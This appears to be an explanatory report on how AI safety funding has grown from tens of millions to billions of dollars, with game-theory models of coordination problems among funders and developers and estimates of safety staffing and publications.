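# The growth of AI safety funding and the problem of coordination

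## What is the argument that safety funding needs coordination?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, through technical work or policy. Around 2020, the field received a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Funding is now far larger and may multiply again as the owners of AI companies turn shares into charitable donations. This growth has raised the concern that when money arrives quickly from funders who make decisions separately, some of it will be wasted, and it may even increase the danger from AI.

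Technical AI safety studies and changes AI systems themselves. Its researchers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, monitor what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do, or try to understand a model's internal computations. The policy branch of AI safety is part of AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, agreements and company policies that steer how people build and use AI, as well as the study of them. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more.

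Writers define "safety" differently. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate technical research topics from a list of 105, and tied importance to harms above 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also include biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. A grant for fairer hiring software fits the wider definition but probably not the narrower one, so any total for safety funding depends on the definition used.

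Four groups fund or carry out AI safety research. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which now runs funds that outside donors can join, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Nonprofit institutes and university groups do much of the work that philanthropic funders support. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), pay for in-house safety research and also decide how fast capabilities advance. Governments make the rules, fund some research, and run AI security institutes, which test advanced AI and study its risks. Nobody sets a common budget or research plan for all four groups.

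### Free riding and assurance

In a coordination problem, parties who decide separately end up with a result that all or most of them like less than one they could reach together. This can happen even when everyone sees the better result. The two main kinds need different solutions.

Free riding, which means benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it, arises with public goods. A good is public when one party's use does not use it up and others cannot easily be excluded. Blomquist and colleagues contrast it with a club good such as a satellite network, which many can share but an owner can restrict, and with a common good such as ocean fish, which are open to all but can run out. A published method for catching deception in AI models is a public good, but the computers and specialists that produced it are not, since a researcher who works for one laboratory is unavailable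 to others.

Suppose a safety method costs 10 to develop and, once published, is worth 4 to each of five developers. Together they would gain 20, a net benefit of 10. But a developer that paid for it alone would spend 10 to get 4, so none pays, and all five miss out on that net benefit.

Suppose each of the five developers could develop one such method. If all do so, each spends 10, gets five methods worth 20, and comes out 10 ahead. A developer that holds back while the other four develop theirs spends nothing, gets four methods, and comes out 16 ahead. Holding back is better by 6 whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, no methods are developed and all five get zero. The two-party version of this problem is known in game theory as the prisoner's dilemma.

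The example leaves out several complications. If one developer valued the method at 12, it would pay the whole cost and the others would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called this kind of group a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes be one. Companies also get private returns from safety, through sales, reputation and avoided lawsuits, though Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, judged these incentives weaker in AI than in most industries. Developers could also sign a contract in which each agrees to pay 2 on condition that all the others do. Each would then gain 2, and none could free ride. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes a looser version, in which developers choose which safety projects to support and the government contributes more to projects that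 more developers back.

An assurance problem is milder, because each party would cooperate if it were sure that the others would. For example, two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to slow, A gets 4 by slowing and only 3 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, although both developers prefer mutual slowing. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B to slow. If A believes B will slow with probability *p*, slowing has an expected payoff of 4*p* and racing has one of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* exceeds two thirds.

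If the reward for racing against a rival that has slowed is 5 instead of 3, racing becomes the better choice at every value of *p*, and the assurance problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trust then no longer helps, and somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine or a subsidy. In the original table, A and B would only need good evidence of each other's intentions. Askell and colleagues make the same comparison using the stag hunt, the textbook assurance game. They point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but some changes solve only the stag hunt.

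### Both kinds in AI governance

The usual argument is that parties free ride on one another's safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites this as a reason AI safety may be underfunded by default, and proposes a joint international research project to address it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the shortfall is mainly in exploratory research, where the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others.

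When a project is too big for one funder, each funder needs assurance that others will contribute. The specialists whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated eight topics as highly important but did not expect $10 million over two years to achieve much in them. Some were security engineering problems, such as protecting the hardware and software supply chain, and others involved understanding in depth how models reason. A funder with $10 million has little reason to start on any of these unless it expects others to provide the rest of the money.

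Even without a conflict of interest, two funders may pay for the same study because neither knows of the other's grant. A shared list of grants would fix this. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that funders and newcomers without a ranking of priorities will drift toward the most visible laboratories and the prevailing lines of research.

People also see a coordination problem in the pace of AI development, but they disagree about which kind it is. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The statement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able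 to Pace the Frontier*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' headline called this a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

AI companies may face an assurance problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A company has an assurance problem if it would slow down when its rivals did, and a prisoner's dilemma if it would use their restraint to pull ahead, but companies in either position can make the same public statements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's June 2026 proposal that leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause. The proposal fits an assurance problem, but it is weak evidence because proposals are easy to make. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out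 in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that even a company that sincerely wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards unless someone outside can enforce the promise.

Similar questions arise between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. In its "Trust" world, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race. In its "Preemption" world, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, a race is the only stable outcome. Which world the states are in depends partly on their beliefs, especially about how bad losing control of AI would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the premise that racing serves a state's own interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds conditions under which both racing and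 restraint are stable for competing companies.

Free riding is another argument for coordination. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that caution benefits society broadly, while whoever slows down or limits a product bears the costs. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a common pace. Katja Grace questioned on the AI Impacts blog whether coordinating is so hard. She observed that four of the people in the race, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, themselves say that AI poses a huge risk, and asked what would stop them if they decided together to pause.

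### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case for coordination has six premises.

1. Money for AI safety research is growing faster than the staff and institutions that decide where it goes.
2. Funders, researchers, developers and governments mostly make their decisions separately.
3. Research findings are largely public goods, so each party has a reason to leave the cost to others, and some projects pay off only if several parties commit to them at once.
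4. Developers compete on speed, and each hesitates to slow down without assurance about its rivals.
5. Developers can use the results of safety research to build or release more capable systems sooner.
6. More money does not by itself change any of these incentives.

If the premises hold and the effects are large enough, two conclusions follow. The *inefficiency claim*, which rests mainly on premises 1 to 3, is that a substantial share of the money pays for duplicate work, goes to the wrong work or sits idle. The *risk claim*, which rests mainly on premises 4 and 5, is that more safety research leaves the world no safer, or even less safe. Either claim can be true without the other. Funders might waste half their money and still make AI safer with the rest. They might also spend every dollar efficiently on methods that developers then use to develop AI faster.

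Premise 3 does not by itself support the inefficiency claim. Free riding leads to too little funding, and a philanthropist who pays the 10 solves the five developers' problem. Free riding would produce waste only if something else also happened, such as a grant replacing money that a developer would have spent anyway. It would therefore be useful to know whether in-house safety budgets shrink, or grow more slowly, when outside funding rises.

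Grant records are more direct evidence on the claim, because they can show how often funders pay for overlapping projects, how much money stays unspent, and how far spending departs from what specialists consider most valuable. Some overlap is useful, since two teams working on the same question can check each other's results. Money can also go unspent for reasons other than a lack of coordination. Staff at Coefficient Giving say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that critical gaps remain for which they have received no good applications, and that finding people to fill them takes far more staff time per dollar. Hiring more staff might solve that problem without any agreement among funders. The most informative comparison would be between funders who pool their plans and similar funders who do not, with the time spent on coordination weighed against its benefits.

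Grant records are nearly useless for testing the risk claim. That requires evidence of whether developers release models sooner, give them more freedom to act, or cut other precautions once a safety method exists. Taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risky act safer is called risk compensation. It also matters whether the research itself raises capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-capability entanglement", meaning that work on some safety measures may also advance what AI systems can do. Safety-washing, in which a company presents work that mainly serves capability or reputation as progress in safety, would also count if it leads regulators or customers to become less cautious.

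The effect of a safeguard on total risk depends on how strongly developers respond to it. For example, a safeguard might halve the chance of a serious accident with each release of a new model. If developers then release 50% more models, total risk still falls by about a quarter. If they double the number of releases, the gain disappears, and if they triple it, total risk is about 50% higher than before the safeguard.

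## How much money goes into AI safety research, and how fast has it grown?

Philanthropic funders gave about $40 million for AI safety in 2019, about $80 million in 2023 and roughly half a billion dollars in 2025. Their plans for 2026 add up to almost $2 billion, but by early November less than half of that was in recorded grants or specific commitments. Government money is harder to assign to a year, and the available figure for in-house safety research at AI companies is a guess. The philanthropic figures are the best test of whether funding is growing faster than the people who allocate it can handle, because they mostly come from lists of actual grants.

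### Estimates up to 2024

The early figures are rough. Stephen McAleese collected several in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) before making his own estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, used Open Philanthropy's grant database to estimate that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good) spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million. Ord's range includes the 2019 figure, so the two estimates don't show whether spending rose or fell between those years.

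McAleese made his own estimate by adding up, for each year, the AI safety grants in the main funds' public grant lists. He counted research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. When Open Philanthropy gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that mostly supports individuals and new projects, he subtracted that money from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting it twice.

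For 2023, McAleese estimated about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributed Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. These add up to about $80 million. He also charted some large individual donations, so philanthropic funding that year was at least that much.

Adding the figures for three funders gives an estimate of about $110 million for 2024. Longterm Wiki attributes a figure of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy to McAleese, though it mislabels this spending as "total funding raised". SFF reports $41 million for the year, and the Long-Term Future Fund planned to spend a little over $5 million on AI safety. McAleese's chart provides a rough check. It shows an average rise of about $13 million a year, which would bring the total from near zero in 2014 to about $130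 million in 2024.

Grant databases miss some of the money. For 2023, McAleese added about $32 million of in-house research at companies, $11 million of academic funding, and roughly $1 million each from members of the pledge organisation Giving What We Can and from other individuals. He also listed two $10 million company programmes, the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Adding these to the $80 million gives about $145 million. This total overstates spending in 2023, because the companies announced their two programmes in October and December, and the AI Safety Fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025.

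Growth was also uneven. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that Open Philanthropy's annual funding for technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. A single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million of the 2017 total. McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022. The fund closed after the exchange went bankrupt that November. If the 2021 peak is comparable with McAleese's figure of $46 million for 2023, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, cut its giving by more than 40% over the same period that ChatGPT made AI a public issue.

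### Philanthropy in 2025 and 2026

The fullest source for recent years is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. Manifund last revised it on 1 November 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses from public information, and some changed considerably after the July edition. The table shows the July and November estimates for 2026, in millions of dollars.

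| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026, as of July | Expected for 2026, as of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | not listed | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 10 | 40 |
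| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,793 | 1,852 |

The two totals for 2026 nearly match only because large revisions cancelled out. The figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, fell by $150 million, while Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, was added at $100 million. The July figure for Longview came from doubling the apparent half-year rise in its published running total. The November figure is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

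Coefficient Giving's $1 billion makes up more than half of the expected total and covers catastrophic risks of every kind. By mid-October, its public database listed only $286.9 million of 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. Some large grants were missing, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research nonprofit Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. If all three belong to 2026, they bring the total to about $527 million.

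The figure for 2025 is more reliable but has the same weaknesses. It combines $324.3 million from the AI fund with $85 million from the general fund, some of which may have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new groups). That is more than the database shows for the whole AI fund, so the 2025 records are incomplete too.

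By 2025, Coefficient Giving had expanded its AI safety funding by making many more grants of about the same size. McAleese put its average AI safety grant at $1.67 million and its total at $336 million, which implies about 200 grants in all the years up to 2023. In 2025 alone, the AI fund made 189 grants averaging $1.72 million. Growing this way takes more work than making larger grants if each grant needs its own investigation. The 75 grants listed so far for 2026 average $3.2 million, not counting the large ones that the database leaves out.

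The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest newcomer. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI cofounder who runs the Foundation's AI resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models themselves. Only the last of these is technical AI safety, and its share of the $130 million is unknown. According to Manifund, the Foundation had still not published a list of these grants on 1 November. Manifund's $250 million figure is a projection from the $130 million and the Foundation's wider spending plans.

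Several other entries are upper limits. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, has said it will give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, which also include animal welfare and democracy. Astralis said in August that it had mobilised more than $60 million and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November.

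SFF has the most consistent record, with annual totals of $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Most of this money goes to reducing extinction risk from AI. SFF expected its main 2026 round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but it recommended $63 million. Tallinn provided $34 million of this. The other $29 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, who was the first person to join SFF as a second funder.

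A cautious estimate for 2026, counting only money that funders have recorded or specifically described, is about $840 million. About $710 million of this consists of $527 million from Coefficient Giving, $64 million from SFF, $60 million from Astralis, an expected $45 million from the first round of Lightcone Commons (a pool whose donors share a panel of evaluators) and $16 million from two small funders. The other $130 million is from the OpenAI Foundation. The year's total will probably be higher because funders publish grants late, but it is unclear how much higher.

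### Governments

The British government was early to spend on this scale. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems), which became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $159 million in itemised grants from the institute. It also lists $74 million from ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. McAleese noted that Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the National Science Foundation's $20 million, which covered 2023 and 2024.

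Congress was considering a maximum of $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) ranked below the sums announced by the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it works with two federal research agencies on AI Forge, a programme that funds university research on interpreting and controlling AI, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year.

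Philanthropists have probably given more to AI safety than governments in the years after 2023, although *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes from its grant count that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The paper's itemised grants from all funders total about $335 million for 2024 through June 2026, but Coefficient Giving's AI fund alone recorded almost that much in 2025, so the count misses too much philanthropic money to support the conclusion. Governments may have given more in 2023 itself, when Britain's £100 million exceeded the $80 million that McAleese found in the three main funds, but only if the whole British sum is counted in the year it was announced.

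Britain's largest package came in October 2026, when the government set out around £600 million ($800 million) of AI spending ahead of its Budget. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) called it security funding in the headline, but only some of the listed items concern security. The items add up to £621 million.

| Use | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 165 | 27% |
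| Cyber defence | 130 | 21% |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 19% |
| Investment in British AI companies | 60 | 10% |
| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 | 10% |
| Local AI work by regional mayors | 30 | 5% |
| Research on AI's economic impact | 23 | 4% |
| Chip design academy | 18 | 3% |
| Prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | 15 | 2% |

The AI Security Institute's £120 million is the only item that clearly pays for research on AI models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes its purpose as testing new systems, studying their risks and developing technical standards. At the exchange rate Reuters used, this is about $160 million, more than three times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. Reuters doesn't say what period the money covers, so an annual figure would be speculation.

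Biosecurity and cyber defence together receive £295 million, nearly half the package. Most of the biosecurity money, £100 million, goes to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The other £65 million pays for surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens. One cyber project will use AI agents to defend British networks, and another will search infrastructure for weaknesses. This work could limit the damage if someone misused AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, but it would be just as useful against a natural outbreak or an ordinary hacker, and it would not make AI models more controllable.

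### In-house research at AI companies

The $32 million a year for in-house safety research is McAleese's guess from 2023. He estimated how many safety researchers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the startup Conjecture and what they earned, then roughly doubled the salaries to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. He based the multiplier on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. He assumed that Anthropic had 10 to 40 safety researchers at $600,000 each, and that OpenAI and DeepMind had 5 to 20 each. His range for the four companies combined was $19 million to $54 million.

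McAleese thought the guess was probably too low even then, because a company like OpenAI spends far more on computing than a nonprofit does. It is also too outdated to use for 2026. Reuters put Anthropic's operating expenses for the previous year at more than $12 billion. If 1% of that went to safety research (an arbitrary share), Anthropic alone would have spent more than $120 million, nearly four times McAleese's figure for all four companies.

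AI companies' public statements do not show how much they spend on safety. Zaremba writes that they invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no amount. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its compute over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. The promise would in any case be hard to convert into dollars without knowing what OpenAI paid for the compute.

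Without a public series of in-house budgets, outsiders cannot tell whether philanthropic grants replace money that developers would have spent anyway.

### Why the totals disagree

Estimates of safety funding depend most on what counts as safety. For 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated $9 million for the entire field, while *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives $43.2 million for Open Philanthropy alone. Most of the gap is a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which a strict definition might exclude, given what OpenAI went on to build. Without that grant, Open Philanthropy's total is $13.2 million, still more than the estimate for the field. The British package contains £120 million of safety funding if only research on models counts, £415 million if biosecurity and cyber defence are included, and £621 million if the headline figure is used.

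Funding totals also depend on what evidence is counted. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts only itemised grants and finds about $764 million between 2005 and mid-2026. *Announcing Trace* reports that Manifund's grant database tracks $2.8 billion since 2003. This total is higher partly because the database includes rough estimates where funders publish nothing. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes fast grants for urgent needs, the database shows an estimated $47 million in lifetime giving but can itemise only 9% of it.

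Multi-year grants distort annual funding figures. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. That one grant is larger than 80,000 Hours's estimate for the whole of 2019, so 80,000 Hours must have spread it over several years or left it out. When funding is rising, recording each grant in full in the year of its award makes current spending look too high. Suppose a funder awards $30 million, $60 million and $120 million in successive years, each paid out evenly over three years. In the third year it records $120 million but pays out $70 million ($10 million, $20 million and $40 million from the three awards).

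Many commitments are paid out slowly, and some never are. Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Manifund. Any of these figures could be reported as the Foundation's giving. After FTX failed, recipients had to return some of the Future Fund's grants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021 and made $7.08 million in grants in 2025. McAleese was right to leave the donation out of his chart, where it would have dwarfed everything else.

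Company contributions in kind raise a similar problem. The Cabinet Office presents the AI Biosecurity Lab as having up to £300 million behind it, but only the government's £100 million is cash. OpenAI offers £100 million in computing and model credits along with access to its models, and Anthropic offers up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) makes the same distinction. Credits can save a laboratory money, but they cannot pay its staff, and they may cost the company much less than their listed price. In the same month, Nvidia committed computing that it valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

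Investments in safety startups complicate the count further. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds about $268 million of venture capital in these companies, from investors who expect a return. Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. One list could therefore count the same money as AI safety funding and another could count it as a donation to global health.

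Double counting is a fairly small problem in Manifund's list. Lightcone Commons and three of the smaller funders (Manifund itself, the training organisation BlueDot Impact and the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) pass on some money from other funders on the list, but together they account for only $68 million of the expected total for 2026. If all of that were duplicated, and Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF were also part of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the total would fall by about 5%. The risk of double counting is greater when someone adds recipients' announcements to funders' totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one research nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, among others, and those three funders' own figures may already include this money.

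### Ranges and growth rates

The table gives ranges for the years with usable estimates. The figures for 2017 and 2020 are meant to cover spending from all sources, except the upper figure for 2017, which covers only Open Philanthropy's spending. The government column lists announced sums, some of which cover several years.

| Year | Philanthropy | Governments | In-house at companies |
|---|---|---|---|
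| 2017 | $9–43 million | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| 2019 | about $40 million | no figure | no figure |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| 2023 | at least $80 million | UK £100 million; US science foundation $10 million | $19–54 million (a guess) |
| 2024 | $110–130 million | US science foundation $10 million | no figure |
| 2025 | $480–570 million | no comparable figure | no figure |
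| 2026 | $0.7–1.85 billion | UK institute £120 million extra | no figure |

The lower figure for 2025 leaves out Coefficient Giving's general fund for catastrophic risks. The lower figure for 2026 is the cautious count, which excludes the OpenAI Foundation, and the upper figure is the sum of everyone's expectations.

A growth rate is only meaningful if both years cover the same funders. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund have figures for both 2023 and 2025. Together they gave about $80 million in 2023 and about $360 million in 2025, when Coefficient Giving's AI fund gave $324.3 million, SFF $35 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $1.2 million. Spending therefore grew by a factor of 4.5 in two years, or about 110% a year. Growth from 2019 to 2023 was slower, from $40 million to $80 million, or about 19% a year.

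The 110% growth rate could be too high. Coefficient Giving has reorganised its funds since 2023, and the AI fund may include types of grant that McAleese left out. Even if using the same definition would have doubled Open Philanthropy's 2023 figure, annual growth would still have been about 70%. Larger multi-year awards could also have inflated the 2025 figure.

Manifund's totals suggest even faster growth in 2026, by a factor of 3.3, but they compare recorded grants with plans. For Coefficient Giving, they also compare two funds with everything the organisation spends on catastrophic risks. SFF's totals are more comparable from year to year, and they rose by about 80%.

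Nearly all of the measured growth between 2023 and 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, whose giving rose by about $278 million. SFF's rose by $5 million and the Long-Term Future Fund's fell by $3 million. In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the philanthropic money on Manifund's list, so one institution made most of the decisions about how to divide that money. Other funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026, up from $157 million in 2025. They include the OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons, which gave nothing in 2025. The problem of many large funders deciding separately is therefore mostly new to AI safety philanthropy, and earlier grant records are little help in predicting how serious it will be.

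## How many people do the research, and how much do they publish?

The fullest available count found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in September 2025. It leaves out many academics and probably many company staff. The workforce has grown by somewhere between 17% and 40% a year since 2022, much more slowly than philanthropic funding. The number of safety papers, narrowly defined, has grown much faster than the workforce, but broader counts show little change in safety's share of AI research.

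### The count of September 2025

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy, and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each employs. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time researchers make one. Three of the technical organisations had closed by 2025. The other 67 had 604 FTEs, and the non-technical organisations had about 500.

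He found the organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers by judgement after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's published work. Where only some of the staff work on safety, he guessed the fraction.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest employer on the list, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. Anthropic has 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Together, these four companies account for only 15% of the technical total. About three quarters of the technical organisations have ten people or fewer.

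### How fast has the workforce grown?

McAleese fitted curves to his data for 2010 to 2025. The curves gave annual growth rates of 21% for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organisations, and about 30% for both non-technical FTEs and non-technical organisations. The 30% is hard to interpret because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical data. A straight line adds the same number every year, so its percentage growth falls over time.

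A bigger problem with the staff figures is that McAleese's model gives each organisation its present staff in every year since its founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic in 2021, the year Anthropic started. This makes the estimates for the early years too high and the growth rate too low. A reader who was in the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 researchers then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

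His separate 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, but some of it may reflect the longer 2025 list, which includes organisations that already existed in 2022. To show the size of this effect, the second column of the table gives his 2022 estimate, and the third gives the combined present staff of all the organisations on the 2025 list that were operating in 2022.

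| | 2022, as estimated then | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 | Yearly growth from the first figure | Yearly growth from the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 386 | 604 | 26% | 16% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 294 | 489 | 70% | 18% |
| All | 400 | 680 | 1,093 | 40% | 17% |

(The non-technical organisations he itemises add up to 489, slightly less than his rounded 500.)

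The higher rates are probably overestimates, because they count organisations that McAleese missed in 2022 as new. The lower rates are probably underestimates, because they assume that no existing organisation has hired anyone since 2022. For technical staff the two are fairly close, and a true figure of 20% to 25% a year seems plausible. For non-technical staff the range is too wide to be much use. McAleese also notes that 45 researchers used the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 did by 2025. That suggests fast growth, although researchers choose their own tags and a fashionable label attracts people who were already doing the work.

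Even with growth of 40% a year, the workforce would only have doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the main philanthropic funders' spending grew 4.5-fold. Some of the extra money may have gone on computing and higher salaries, and some on people missing from the list. The comparison supports the idea that funding is growing faster than the field's capacity, but it doesn't show whether the people who choose the grants are overstretched, since most of the 1,100 are not grantmakers.

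### Who is missing from the count?

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, while many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The researcher put the Center's own technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 on the list, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted the main point and agreed that his total would leave out someone who divides their time between testing models' general abilities and developing alignment methods.

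Other readers thought the company figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations). He had estimated their size partly from their research agendas and publications. He agreed that he could be underestimating the fast-growing companies, and that staff who sometimes work on safety could add a lot to the effective total.

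The list also contains overcounts. The non-technical list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese offered to lower the figure. The omissions are still probably larger than the overcounts, because he was adding organisations he had never come across as readers pointed them out.

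No complete count for 2026 seems to exist, but newer figures are available for the UK's AI Security Institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in May. The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams. If the institute's figure is right, its technical staff is at least twice what McAleese estimated, though it is unclear how much of the difference comes from hiring since September 2025. McAleese estimated that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had 10 full-time equivalents. The New York Times put that centre's budget at about $10 million for the year, which could not cover both a staff as large as the British one and the computing they need.

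### How many papers are about safety?

Four groups have counted safety papers, and each drew the boundary in a different place.

| Count | Where it looked | What it included | Growth | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Three academic databases | Ethics, policy, privacy, fairness, explainability, robustness, alignment | Strong from 2015 | No figure |
| ETO | English-language AI articles of all kinds | Robustness, explainability, bias, alignment; little policy | Up 312%, 2018 to 2023 | About 2% |
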